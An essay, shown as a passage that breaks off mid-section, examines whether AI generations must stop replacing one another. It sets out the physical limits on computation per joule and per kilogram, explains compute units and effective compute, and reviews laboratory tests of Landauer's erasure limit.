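# Could AI progress ever stop? Physical limits and the obsolescence of AI generations

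## The question and the terms needed to answer it

AI systems come in generations, and so far each generation has made the one before it out of date. Whether this could ever end depends partly on physics, because the machines that run AI can do only so much computing with a given amount of matter and energy. It also depends on software, which affects how much use people can get out of each step of computing, and on economics, which affects whether people give up an old system for a new one.

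The question came up in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a February 2026 episode of AXRP, a podcast about research on the risks of AI. Assadi, who works at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI developers, asked the host, Daniel Filan, whether he found it implausible that AI progress would keep making earlier AIs obsolete after humans had become obsolete. Filan thought continued progress "pretty plausible", but he could also imagine a day when no improvements are left to make "per atom of matter", which he called "a very in-the-limit argument". Assadi granted that the idea was not crazy in the abstract, but said that day seemed quite far away.

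The question matters because Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* argues that AIs with their own property would leave human property alone, since any AI that helped rob humans might be robbed next. AIs would most naturally fear this if they expected to become obsolete, as humans had before them.

An in-the-limit claim describes where a process must end if it runs long enough, without giving a date. The writer Holden Karnofsky makes a well-known one about the economy in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, where he repeats his calculation that another 8,200 years of growth at 2% a year would require several economies the size of today's for every available atom. In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, he reports that a common reaction is roughly "call me in a few thousand years". That is a fair reply from someone planning for the next decade, but a worse one when an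 argument relies on AI progress never ending, because then a last generation of AI matters however late it comes.

### The argument in premises

Filan only gestured at the argument. Spelled out, it goes like this:

1. There is a maximum amount of computation that a given quantity of matter and energy can perform.
2. There is a maximum amount of usefulness that a given amount of computation can yield.
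3. A new generation of AI makes an old one obsolete only by getting more computation out of matter and energy, or more usefulness out of computation.
4. So the replacement of one generation by the next must end.

The evidence for a cap on computation comes from physics and engineering. Thermodynamics sets a minimum amount of heat for erasing one bit of information (the Landauer limit), laboratory experiments test that limit, and engineers estimate how much room present chips have left to improve. The cap on usefulness has weaker support. Its numbers come from comparing AI training with human learning and then guessing how far a learning algorithm could outdo a brain. The claim about what makes an AI obsolete is economic. The evidence on it includes the record of how fast new models displace old ones. There are also arguments, two of which Assadi improvised on the podcast, that social change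 or fashion could outdate an AI that is already as efficient as possible. Growth models address how soon progress might end, not whether the premises are true.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow. A quantity can have a ceiling and still rise forever in smaller and smaller steps. Suppose the ceiling is 100, the first generation reaches 50, and each later generation closes half of the remaining gap, reaching 75, then 87.5 and so on. Every generation is then followed by a better one.

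In practice, cost would probably end a series of ever-smaller improvements. After ten generations the remaining gap is below 0.1, and at some point a gain that small is no longer worth the cost of training a new model. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) gives a stricter reason in a footnote: a fixed stock of hardware can run only a finite (though incredibly large) number of distinct algorithms. One or more of these must be the best, so a series of strict improvements among them must eventually end.

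Because the list is finite, a fixed machine can't get ever more valuable results from the same number of computations, so long as people go on valuing the same things. This also helps answer an objection from Karnofsky's readers, that creativity could go on making life better without using more material. But if what people want keeps changing, the best entry on the list changes with it, and an old AI can lose its place to a new one that is no more efficient.

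### The units

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Floating-point is a format computers use for numbers that may have a fractional part. Multiplying a table of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers by a list of 1,000 numbers takes a million multiplications and almost a million additions, or about 2 million FLOP. Neural networks spend most of their computation on calculations of this kind. For scale, *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates that a human's lifetime learning takes 10^24 FLOP.

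A count of FLOP means little without the precision, which is how many bits the chip uses for each number. A chip can use 16, 8 or 4 bits (FP16, FP8 and FP4), and shorter numbers take less energy per operation but give rougher results.

FLOP/J, floating-point operations per joule, measures a chip's energy efficiency. A joule is about the energy it takes to lift an apple by a metre. A watt is one joule per second, so FLOP/s per watt is the same as FLOP/J. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives up to 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/J at 16 bits for Nvidia's H100 AI chip. At that rate, the 10^24 FLOP of a human lifetime of learning would take about 7 × 10^11 joules, or 200 megawatt-hours. Davidson and colleagues use a higher figure for present chips, about 10^13 FLOP/J. Their calculation of the limit assumes 8-bit numbers, so precision may explain some of the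 sevenfold difference.

The words "up to" in Epoch AI's figure matter, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) deals with this by separating "logical compute", the computation that the model itself calls for, from the physical resources spent on it. Efficiency is then logical compute divided by energy, where energy is power multiplied by time:

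efficiency = logical compute / (power × time)

A cluster that draws one megawatt for a day uses 8.6 × 10^10 joules. If it performs 4.3 × 10^22 FLOP of the model's work in that day, its efficiency is 5 × 10^11 FLOP/J, regardless of the efficiency listed on its chips' data sheet. Dividing by a physical quantity helps separate real gains from changes in bookkeeping, since it is otherwise easy to redefine "compute" every time the engineering improves.

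An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten, so six OOMs are a factor of a million. When gains multiply, their OOMs add up. If chips become 100 times as efficient (2 OOMs) and the software they run becomes 1,000 times as efficient (3 OOMs), the combined gain is 5 OOMs, or 100,000 times.

Effective compute combines hardware and software into one number. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that researchers often define it as training compute multiplied by the "compute efficiency gain", the factor by which better software has cut the compute needed for a given capability. If software has become three times as efficient since some reference year, a training run of 10^26 FLOP has an effective compute of 3 × 10^26 FLOP, because the reference year's software would have needed that much to produce an equally capable model. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software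 intelligence explosion be?* (2025) estimates that hardware and software together have recently increased the effective compute used to develop AI about tenfold a year, or 3 orders of magnitude (OOMs) every three years.

The software factor is the uncertain part of this number. Three per year is a standard estimate, which Anson Ho and colleagues made in 2024 from models of 2012 to 2023. But the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16 to 60 per year for models of 2023 to 2025. That range measures how quickly the compute needed to match an earlier model's capability falls, and it includes refinements that developers make after the main training run. With a factor of 60, the run in the example would count as 6 × 10^27 FLOP. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that such estimates can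 disagree partly because some innovations save more in larger runs, so the measured gain depends on the scale and on which older algorithm is used for comparison. Effective compute is still useful for rough comparisons, but it isn't a precise measurement.

An AI system is obsolete when, for every paid task, some newer system would do the work better or more cheaply. If an old model sorts a thousand invoices for $1 and a newer one does it for 20 cents with no more mistakes, the old model is no longer the best choice for invoices. But it is not obsolete if it still transcribes an hour of speech for 5 cents and the cheapest newer system of the same quality costs 8 cents. This definition is stricter than ordinary usage, in which people call a model obsolete as soon as a better one tops the rankings.

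### Three meanings of "progress stops"

Someone who says that AI progress will stop may mean that efficiency will stop rising, so that a joule yields no more FLOP than it did the year before and a FLOP yields no more capability. Filan meant this when he mentioned atoms.

Or they may mean that total capacity stops growing. Capacity is efficiency multiplied by the amount of hardware and energy in use, so it can grow through building alone. At present, building adds more to that growth than efficiency does. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, while the energy efficiency of leading chips rises by about 40% a year. If both trends describe roughly the same chips, the power that each year's new chips draw must be growing by about 80% a year. Building could also continue long after efficiency stalls.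 Davidson and colleagues estimate that AI's share of the world's electricity could rise 100-fold and that solar power on Earth could raise the economy's energy capture some 3,000-fold, a combined factor of 300,000.

The remaining meaning, that new systems stop replacing old ones, is the one that matters for Assadi's argument, and it doesn't simply follow from the other two. Efficiency could stall while replacement continued, because a bigger system can make a smaller one obsolete. Eth and Davidson describe GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, as basically a scaled-up version of its predecessor GPT-2. GPT-3 could hold a conversation and write working code, while GPT-2 mostly produced incoherent text. So the third premise, that new generations replace old ones only by being more efficient, is false while capacity is still growing. It becomes defensible once the stock of matter and energy stops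 growing, which must eventually happen if the number of atoms within reach is finite.

Replacement could also stop while capacity kept growing. If nobody could improve on the best model, even by making it bigger, it would not become obsolete, but people might keep building data centres to run more copies of it.

### Ends that could come sooner

Physical limits set only an upper bound on how far AI could progress. Davidson and colleagues leave human constraints out of their estimates because physical limits are easier to analyse, and they warn that diminishing returns, regulation or something else could slow progress long before it reaches those limits.

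Cost and time could constrain AI progress, though neither has much to do with how many computations an atom can perform. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that, as of 2025, the power needed to train the most advanced models was doubling every year, which adds to the cost of training. Developers have also been running training for longer, and Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to this. If training runs stop getting longer, training compute could grow more slowly after 2027, unless developers make up for it with more chips.

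People could also decide to stop. Eth and Davidson's forecasts describe what happens "by default", and they leave open the possibility that powerful parties will coordinate to avoid a bad outcome. The further AI is from its limits, the harder such a decision would be to enforce. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes two trends that make inspection harder: each year, a dollar buys more FLOP and each FLOP yields more performance. If software alone cuts the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, a training run that occupies 9,000 chips today would need only 1,000 of the same chips in two years, and inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller collections of hardware. At the physical limits these trends would end, and a treaty threshold set in chips would keep corresponding to the same capability.

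## What physics says about the maximum computation per joule and per kilogram

The argument that AI progress must end starts from the premise that a given quantity of matter and energy can do only so much computing. Physicists have two different reasons for believing this. First, the energy a computer uses leaves it as heat, and thermodynamics sets a minimum for some of that heat, which limits computation per joule. Second, a computer contains energy, including its mass, and quantum mechanics ties the energy in a system to how fast the system can change, which limits how fast each kilogram can compute.

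### Why erasing a bit releases heat

The limit per joule goes back to Rolf Landauer's 1961 paper *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process*. Landauer, a physicist at IBM, pictured a bit as a particle in one of two valleys with a hill between them. The left valley stands for 0 and the right for 1. He then considered an operation he called RESTORE TO ONE, which leaves the particle in the right valley wherever it began.

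If the operator knows where the particle is, this need not use up any energy. A particle on the right can stay there. A particle on the left needs a push to get over the hill, but the operator can recover the energy of the push as the particle rolls down the other side. But these are two different procedures, and a computer normally applies the same push regardless of the data.

Landauer argued that, without friction, no single push, however it varies over time, can bring the particle to rest on the right both when it starts in the left valley and when it starts in the right one. Frictionless motion can also run backwards, and the reversed push would have to send a particle at rest on the right sometimes to the left valley and sometimes leave it where it is. Mechanics allows only one outcome from one starting point, so the operation needs friction, which produces heat.

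Landauer called an operation logically irreversible if its input cannot always be determined from its output. Erasing a bit is the simplest example. AND is also irreversible. It gives 1 only when both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. NOT, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, is reversible.

Landauer's abstract put the heat at "typically of the order of kT" per irreversible operation, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. A short derivation of the exact figure appears in a paper by Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*. It uses entropy, which measures how many microscopic states a system might be in. A random bit might be in either of two states, so it has an entropy of k ln 2. After erasure it can be in only one, so its entropy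 is zero. The second law of thermodynamics forbids total entropy to fall, which means that the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. Surroundings at temperature T gain entropy by absorbing heat, at a rate of T joules per unit of entropy, and therefore:

heat per erased bit ≥ kT ln 2

At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, this comes to 2.9 × 10^-21 joules, so a joule pays for at most 3.5 × 10^20 erasures.

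This limit applies only to erasing information. Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), recalls that von Neumann speculated that every logical operation must dissipate kT ln 2, which proved false. A reversible computer, which never discards information, can in principle avoid the limit. Landauer thought such a machine would fill up with intermediate results and be of no practical use, until Charles Bennett showed in 1973 how to run any computation reversibly. In *Zig-Zag Path to Understanding* (1994), Landauer wrote that most of the initially plausible conjectures about physical limits had turned out to be wrong, including some of his own.

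Even a reversible machine must use some energy, because any physical device makes mistakes, and correcting one means erasing the information about what went wrong. Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, estimate that an error rate of ε produces entropy of about ε log(1/ε) per step. With one error in ten billion steps, that is about 3.5 billionths of a bit per step. At room temperature, a joule would then power about 10^29 steps, hundreds of millions of times more than the erasure limit allows.

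### Disputes over the proof

Some philosophers of physics doubt that anyone has properly proved Landauer's principle. Bennett's *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* (2011) reviews their objections. Bennett is a party to the dispute, but he describes his opponents' machines in enough detail for a reader to check where the heat comes from.

Bennett gives most credit to an objection from John Earman and John Norton about Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that watches single molecules and uses what it learns to turn uniform warmth into work, which the second law forbids. A popular explanation of why the demon must fail is that it eventually has to erase its memory, which takes as much work as the demon gained. Earman and Norton object that Landauer's principle itself depends on the second law, so it can't be used to defend that law. Bennett grants that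 the principle is, in a sense, a restatement of the second law. This may be a problem for using the principle to explain why the demon fails, but the limit on computers still holds for anyone who accepts the second law.

A machine that could perform an irreversible operation without adding entropy to its surroundings would be a more serious challenge to Landauer's principle. Earman and Norton describe a demon that runs one of two short programs, depending on whether it finds a molecule on the left or the right. Each program is reversible on its own, so the demon seems to add no entropy. Bennett replies that both programs end by returning to the same first instruction, after which the demon's memory no longer shows which program it ran. Merging the two paths therefore erases information, and this step adds the entropy.

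In Orly Shenker's version, turning a gear wheel brings a sliding key back to a neutral position, whether the key started on the left or the right. Bennett points out that the key must have a little room to rattle, or the gears would jam. During the turn, the barrier between the two paths disappears and the key can rattle over twice the range. Its entropy rises by k ln 2, just as the entropy of a gas rises when it leaks into an empty container, and squeezing the key back into its original range takes work.

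Shenker also argues that the bits in an ordinary computation aren't random, because the starting state determines all of them, so no two paths ever really merge. But in Bennett's view, this makes erasure more wasteful. Erasing a random bit moves its entropy into the surroundings, so total entropy need not rise, but if the bit's value follows from what is already known, erasing it adds k ln 2 of entropy to the surroundings with no decrease elsewhere to offset it.

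Other critics hold that reversible operations must also dissipate at least kT ln 2. Bennett answers them with explicit models of reversible machines. If these critics were right, the ceiling on computation per joule would be lower, so their objection supports the premise that there is a ceiling.

### Whether a colder computer gets more from a joule

The minimum heat released by erasing a bit is proportional to temperature, so a computer at 3 kelvin could erase about 3.5 × 10^22 bits per joule, a hundred times as many as one at 300 kelvin. But if the surroundings are at 300 kelvin, the energy needed for cooling cancels the whole gain. Even a perfect refrigerator needs 99 joules of work to move one joule of heat from 3 kelvin to 300 kelvin, so each joule used for computing requires 100 joules in total.

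Deep space, at 2.7 kelvin, is cold enough to cool a computer to 3 kelvin, but surfaces that cold radiate very little heat. At 3 kelvin, a square metre facing empty space radiates only about 1.5 millionths of a watt more than it absorbs. A computer at that temperature would need a radiator with about the area of Texas to get rid of one megawatt, a modest amount for a data centre.

A civilisation could get more computation from each joule by waiting for the universe to cool further. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, suggest that advanced civilisations may already be doing this, which would explain why nobody has seen any. They call it aestivation, the summer equivalent of hibernation. As the universe expands, its background radiation cools, and after about 1.4 trillion years the temperature would settle near 2.7 × 10^-30 kelvin. A joule saved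 until then would allow about 10^30 times as many erasures as it does now. On these figures, converting the Earth's mass to energy at that point could power more computation than converting the whole observable universe to energy today.

A civilisation could also get more computation from the same energy by computing slowly. Using power heats the civilisation, so the more power it draws, the more energy it needs to erase each bit. Sandberg and colleagues find that the total number of erasures from a fixed stock of energy is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the power, so using the stock sixteen times as fast would halve the total.

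Bennett and colleagues reply that waiting gains nothing, at least for a very long time. The background's temperature matters only if the computer has to dump its entropy there. Today it doesn't have to, because the universe is full of systems out of equilibrium with each other, and any of these can absorb entropy. A computer uses up negentropy, the gap between a system's entropy and the maximum it could have, and one bit of negentropy is enough to erase one bit of information at any temperature.

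A perfect engine running between a litre of water at 350 kelvin and another at 300 kelvin could power the erasure of about 2.6 × 10^24 bits before both litres reached 325 kelvin. This number doesn't depend on the temperature of deep space, so delaying the computation would not increase it.

Bennett and colleagues argue that a civilisation would benefit from waiting only after it had taken control of all the matter it could reach and used up every such difference within it. They caution that their model of the cosmic background is crude, and that a more realistic one might invalidate both the original argument and their reply.

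I find no reason in this exchange to doubt the ceiling itself.

Both sides agree that computing must eventually end, but they disagree about when to compute. Sandberg and colleagues accept a limit because the final temperature is above zero, so finite resources allow only a finite number of irreversible operations. Bennett and colleagues accept one because finite matter has finite negentropy. The dispute does change how to interpret the figure of 3.5 × 10^20 erasures per joule. It is the rate for a machine that uses energy to erase bits and releases its heat at 300 kelvin, as computers on Earth roughly do, rather than a constant of nature.

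### How energy limits speed

The limits per kilogram concern how fast a machine can run, even if it erases nothing. Hans Bremermann proposed an early one in 1962. By Einstein's formula, a mass m contains an energy of mc², where c is the speed of light. Planck's constant h, which is 6.63 × 10^-34 joule-seconds, converts energy into frequency. Dividing one by the other gives, for each kilogram:

c²/h ≈ 1.36 × 10^50 bits per second

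Bremermann based his limit on the uncertainty relation between energy and time, which his critics think he misread. The review article *Quantum speed limits* (2017) calls the validity of his treatment "largely disputed". His number is better supported than his reasoning, because a later theorem gives a result of the same size.

Margolus and Levitin proved that theorem in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (1998). It limits how quickly a quantum system can change from one state to an orthogonal one, meaning a state that a measurement can distinguish from the original with certainty. Flipping a bit from 0 to 1 is a change of this kind.

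A quantum state is a combination of parts, each with a definite energy. Each part behaves like a clock hand that turns at a rate proportional to its energy. The state has become distinct from its starting point when the hands, weighted by the size of each part, point in directions that cancel out. If the average energy is low, most of the weight is on slow hands, and they can't cancel quickly. In symbols, the overlap between the state at the start and at time t is

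S(t) = Σ |cₙ|² e^(−iEₙt/ħ)

where |cₙ|² is the weight of the part with energy Eₙ, and ħ is h divided by 2π. Margolus and Levitin applied the inequality cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x), which is true for every x from zero upwards, to the real part of this sum. Setting the overlap to zero then gives

t ≥ h/4E

where E is the system's average energy above its lowest possible level.

The simplest state that reaches the limit has half its weight at zero energy and half at 2E. The zero-energy hand stands still while the other makes 2E/h turns per second. After half a turn, which takes h/4E, the hands point in opposite directions and cancel. An older limit has the same form but uses the spread of the energy instead of its average. *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics* (Levitin and Toffoli, 2009) proves that a system can reach the two limits combined exactly only when the spread equals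 the average.

A system that swings back and forth between two states can therefore make 4E/h changes per second. One that runs through a long series of new states can make only half as many, 2E/h, or about 3 × 10^33 operations per second for each joule in the machine. The machine does not have to use up this energy. Lloyd describes a logic gate as borrowing energy from a battery and returning it after the operation, so the same joule can in principle be reused many times.

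### The one-kilogram computer

Lloyd applied this result to what he called the "ultimate laptop", a one-kilogram, one-litre computer that puts all of its energy into computing. Its energy is mc², or 9 × 10^16 joules, so it can perform at most 4mc²/h operations per second, or 5.4 × 10^50.

This is exactly four times Bremermann's figure, because Bremermann's formula amounts to one bit per interval of h/E, while a bit flip at the Margolus–Levitin limit takes a quarter of that time. Counting a long series of new states instead of flips back and forth would give twice Bremermann's figure. The number of parts in the machine doesn't change the maximum total rate, because spreading the same energy over twice as many gates halves the speed of each gate.

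Nearly all the energy in an ordinary object is in its mass, so the ultimate laptop would have to turn its matter into radiation to use that energy. Lloyd estimates that it would have a temperature of about 6 × 10^8 kelvin and a memory of 2 × 10^31 bits, and compares it to "a thermonuclear explosion or a little piece of the Big Bang".

Cooling would be just as hard. A surface that hot can radiate away only a limited number of erroneous bits per second, so the machine would overheat unless it made fewer than about one error in ten billion operations. Even then, about 4 × 10^26 watts, roughly the output of the Sun, would have to flow through it. At that rate, it would use the energy equivalent of its own mass in less than a nanosecond. Lloyd concludes that it would need to run below its maximum speed.

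He also gives a more conservative estimate for a kilogram of ordinary matter, which has about 10^25 atomic nuclei. If each nucleus stored a bit, and electrical forces between nuclei and electrons flipped the bits about 10^15 times a second, the total would be around 10^40 operations per second. Getting data in and out would still be slow. At 10^12 bits per second, reading a memory of 10^23 bits one bit at a time would take thousands of years.

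### Can a computer outrun its energy?

Lloyd's figure assumes that each operation takes a computer to a distinct state. *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) shows how to avoid this assumption.

Jordan's design adds a clock to a quantum computer. The clock is a row of quantum bits, exactly one of which is set to 1, and the position of that 1 marks how far the program has got. The clock starts in a blend of many positions, about as many as the program has steps, and this blend moves along the row like a wide, slow wave. Because the wave is so wide, its state at any moment overlaps heavily with its state a moment before, and it passes through only about three distinct states in the entire run, however many gates the program has. Blank steps at either end ensure that none of the work has been done at the start and that, with high probability, all of it has been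 done at the end.

As programs get longer, the ratio of the speed of Jordan's machine to its energy therefore grows without limit. The machine still obeys the Margolus-Levitin theorem, which limits only how fast a system can move through distinct states. So energy alone does not limit the speed of computing, and 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second is not a proven maximum for a kilogram.

Jordan doesn't conclude that computers could be infinitely fast. His design can raise the ratio of speed to energy without limit, but raising the speed itself without limit requires forces between the quantum bits that grow stronger as the program gets longer. Nobody knows whether such a machine could withstand noise. Other physical constraints may still impose a limit, such as how densely a machine can pack its bits and how fast signals can travel between them.

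A rough calculation shows how the speed of light could limit computation in ordinary matter. Atoms in a solid are about 0.2 nanometres apart, and light takes 7 × 10^-19 seconds to cover that distance. If an operation on two neighbouring atoms takes at least that long, a kilogram with 10^25 atoms can perform at most about 10^43 operations per second, whatever its energy. So a maximum can still be defended against Jordan's objection, but this requires more assumptions than the energy limit seemed to need.

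### Limits on memory and size

The density of information has a ceiling of its own, which the physicist Jacob Bekenstein derived by thinking about black holes. An object that falls into a black hole takes its entropy with it, and the hole grows by an amount that depends on the object's energy. If a small object could contain unlimited entropy, dropping it into a hole would reduce the total entropy of the universe, against the second law. For a system of radius R and energy E, the maximum is

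bits ≤ 2πRE/(ħc ln 2)

Bekenstein's bound allows a kilogram within a radius of 5 centimetres to hold about 1.3 × 10^42 bits. Lloyd's fireball holds 2 × 10^31, almost eleven orders of magnitude fewer. Only a black hole reaches the bound. A one-kilogram black hole would hold just 3.8 × 10^16 bits, less than the fireball, because its radius would be only 1.5 × 10^-27 metres. Physicists would need a theory of quantum gravity, which they don't yet have, to determine whether anyone could compute with a black hole. Bekenstein's bound is much too loose to limit any machine that engineers might build.

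The speed of light matters much sooner. Light takes a third of a nanosecond to cross Lloyd's laptop, and each of the laptop's bits could flip about ten billion times in that period. The parts would therefore have to work mostly on their own, which suits a task that divides into independent pieces but not one where each step needs the result of the last. A similar delay affects real machines. A signal takes at least a microsecond to cross a data centre 300 metres long, and a chip running at 2 gigahertz completes 2,000 cycles in that time.

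Communication within a computer takes longer as the computer gets larger. Jordan notes that, at a fixed density, the average distance between two parts grows with the cube root of the number of parts. A machine with a thousand times as many parts therefore needs about ten times as long for a step that links two of them at random. Sandberg and colleagues consider the extreme case of a computer the size of a supercluster of galaxies, which a message would take 326 million years to cross. Adding matter still lets a computer perform more operations, but it can't speed up a chain of steps that depend on distant parts.

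### How close present hardware is

The per-kilogram limits are too far above present hardware to matter in practice. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 10^15 FLOP per second at 16 bits. If the chip weighs 2 kilograms with its board and heat sink, and each FLOP takes 10,000 elementary bit operations, it performs 5 × 10^18 of these operations per second per kilogram. Lloyd's maximum is 32 orders of magnitude higher, and even his estimate for ordinary matter is 21 orders higher. Both assumptions could be wrong by a factor of a thousand without changing the conclusion.

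The per-joule limit is much closer. Reilly and Lloyd estimate that a transistor of the 5-nanometre generation dissipates about 10^-16 joules per irreversible operation. The Landauer limit at room temperature is about 35,000 times lower. In 1961 Landauer expected the minimum heat to be "many orders of magnitude smaller" than the heat from any practically conceivable device. The minimum is still far smaller, but the gap is now only about four and a half orders of magnitude.

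A reliable machine may have to use much more energy than the Landauer minimum. The chance that heat pushes a stored bit over its energy barrier falls exponentially with the barrier's height E, as e^(−E/kT), so reducing that chance to one in 10^20 requires a barrier about 46 kT high. A simple switch that dissipates this much energy per operation uses 66 times the Landauer minimum, however well it is built. A cleverer design could recover some of the energy, because thermodynamics doesn't require the switch to dissipate it.

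The energy needed per operation also depends on speed. According to Bennett and colleagues, in the most physically realistic models of computing, the energy dissipated per operation is inversely proportional to the time allowed, so running twice as fast doubles it. The derivation of kT ln 2 leaves out clock speed, error rate and wiring, all of which matter in a usable computer. Lloyd warns that there is "no guarantee" that anyone will ever reach the limits he calculated. Theory gives the minimum energy for erasing bits at a given temperature, but how close a working device can come to that minimum has to be determined through experiment and engineering.

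## Laboratory tests of the energy limit and of computing below it

For half a century nobody tested Landauer's limit in a laboratory, partly because 3 × 10^-21 joules of heat is so hard to measure. Physicists eventually found a way to calculate the heat instead. If they know the force on a small particle at every moment and can film its movements, they can multiply force by distance along its path to get the energy it passes to its surroundings.

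### Erasing a bit with a bead in water

The first direct test took place in 2012. Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015) describe in *Information and thermodynamics* how their group trapped a silica bead two micrometres wide with a laser that jumped between two spots 10,000 times a second. This reproduced the two valleys of Landauer's imagined bit and the hill between them. The bead represented 0 when it was in the left valley and 1 when it was in the right.

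To erase the bit by setting it to 0, the experimenters spent one second dimming the laser, which lowered the hill from more than 8 kT to about 2.2 kT. They then moved the water past the trap at increasing speed, so drag pushed the bead left. Finally, they stopped the flow and raised the hill over another second. The push lasted between 5 and 40 seconds, and slower pushes released less heat. A 10-second push released about 1.5 kT. A curve fitted to the results levels off at 0.72 kT for an infinitely slow erasure, close to the theoretical limit of kT ln 2, or 0.69 kT.

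The match is closer than the method could guarantee. Each measurement had an error of about 0.15 kT, and the team didn't measure the heat from changing the height of the hill, which their simulations put at about a tenth of the limit. The bead also ended up in the wrong valley at least 5% of the time, because it could escape while the hill was rising. This matters because a sloppy erasure has a lower minimum. If the bead ends in the correct valley with probability p, the minimum heat is

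kT [ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]

This is only 0.49 kT at 95% success and 0.19 kT at 80%. The group therefore averaged the heat over only the successful runs to approximate perfect erasure.

Some runs released less heat than the limit, and a few absorbed heat, because random collisions with water molecules pushed the bead in the right direction. The limit applies to the average, so a computer can't use these chance events to stay below it over many erasures.

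Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, achieved complete erasure by using simulated valleys. Every 10 milliseconds, a computer located a 200-nanometre particle in a camera image, calculated the force that real valleys would exert there, and applied it through electrodes. This let the team make the hill 13 kT high, so the particle was very unlikely to cross it by accident. The work, extrapolated to infinitely slow erasure, was 0.71 ± 0.03 kT.

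Their control experiment is even better evidence. They lowered and raised the hill as before but left out the push, so the particle could finish in either valley and the procedure erased nothing. The extrapolated work fell to 0.05 ± 0.03 kT. If the work measured during erasure had come from friction or faulty equipment, it should have appeared in the control too.

The low figures here also require slow erasure. The natural unit of time in this trap is about 15 seconds, roughly how long the particle takes to drift from one valley to the other. According to the fitted curve, erasing a bit in 15 seconds uses 2.1 kT, and reducing the excess energy above the limit to a tenth of the limit takes about five minutes.

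The measurements also exclude the energy used by the apparatus. In 15 seconds, the 5-milliwatt laser that lit the particle emitted about 0.075 joules, more than 10^19 times the Landauer limit. Excluding this energy is reasonable in a test of the physics, because the laser's light has nothing to do with the energy required for erasure itself, but nobody could build an efficient computer this way.

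*Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation*, a 2025 review, reports a later experiment with unequal valleys in which erasure took less than kT ln 2 of energy. Erasing into the larger valley takes less energy because a particle that starts in the smaller one gains room to move. This doesn't violate the limit, because when the computer next writes random data to the bit, half the time it has to squeeze the particle back into the smaller valley, which takes as much energy as the erasure saved.

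### Magnets and quantum systems

In *Experimental test of Landauer's principle in single-bit operations on nanomagnetic memory bits* (2016), Hong, Lambson and colleagues tested the limit on an array of magnetic dots, which are closer to a computer's memory than a bead in water is. The dots were less than 100 nanometres across. Each dot's magnetisation settles either up or down along its longer axis, and these directions stand for 0 and 1. One magnetic field removed the barrier between the two directions, and another tilted the magnetisation towards 1. The team measured how strongly the dots were magnetised as the fields changed, and used these measurements to calculate the energy lost.

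Five trials at room temperature averaged 1.45 ± 0.35 kT per bit, about twice the limit. Runs between 300 and 400 kelvin gave 1.0 ± 0.22 kT. Hong and colleagues describe their result as within two standard deviations of the limit, which is true of the second figure but not quite of the first. They attribute most of the excess to small misalignments between the dots, and their simulations of ideal magnets gave 0.68 kT. A full sweep of the magnetic fields took 20 minutes.

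This experiment supports the idea that the limit applies to very different kinds of memory, but it is a less precise test than the feedback trap. IEEE Spectrum's *Zeptojoule nanomagnetic switch supports fundamental limit of computing* notes that it also excludes the energy needed to produce the magnetic fields. The same article mentions that a group in Perugia got results for nanomagnets ranging from about 10 to 1,000 times the limit, so even laboratory devices don't always come close to it.

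Physicists have also tested quantum versions of Landauer's principle. *Landauer Bound in the Context of Minimal Physical Principles*, a review, describes one test with a single trapped ion. *Experimentally probing Landauer's principle in the quantum many-body regime* (Aimet, Tajik and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Physics* in 2025) reports a test with two parallel clouds of extremely cold rubidium atoms. The researchers cut the link between the clouds in about 2 milliseconds and tracked the atoms for up to 65 milliseconds. They treated one stretch of the clouds as the system and the rest as its surroundings, then checked a general form of the principle, which relates the system's change in entropy to the energy its surroundings receive.

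The data agreed with theory. But the experiment didn't erase a bit, so it can't show how close a quantum memory could come to the kT ln 2 limit. Very little energy passed between the two parts, so the experiment tested how entropy behaves more than how much heat erasing a bit must release.

### What speed costs

The slow experiments follow a common formula. If an erasure takes a time τ, the average work is about

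W = kT (ln 2 + B/τ)

where B is a time that depends on the device and on how its operator carries out the erasure. B was about 8 seconds for the bead in the laser trap and about 21 seconds for the particle in the feedback trap, whose valleys were further apart.

These long times come from dragging particles through water, and a smaller or lighter device can be much faster. Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026), in *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure*, used a cantilever, a tiny beam fixed at one end, which vibrates about 1,090 times a second. Electric forces created two energy valleys where the tip could settle. For slow erasures, B was about 4 milliseconds, some 2,000 times shorter than for the bead. The group had earlier reached Landauer's limit, with an uncertainty of 1%, in erasures that lasted about a fifth of a second.

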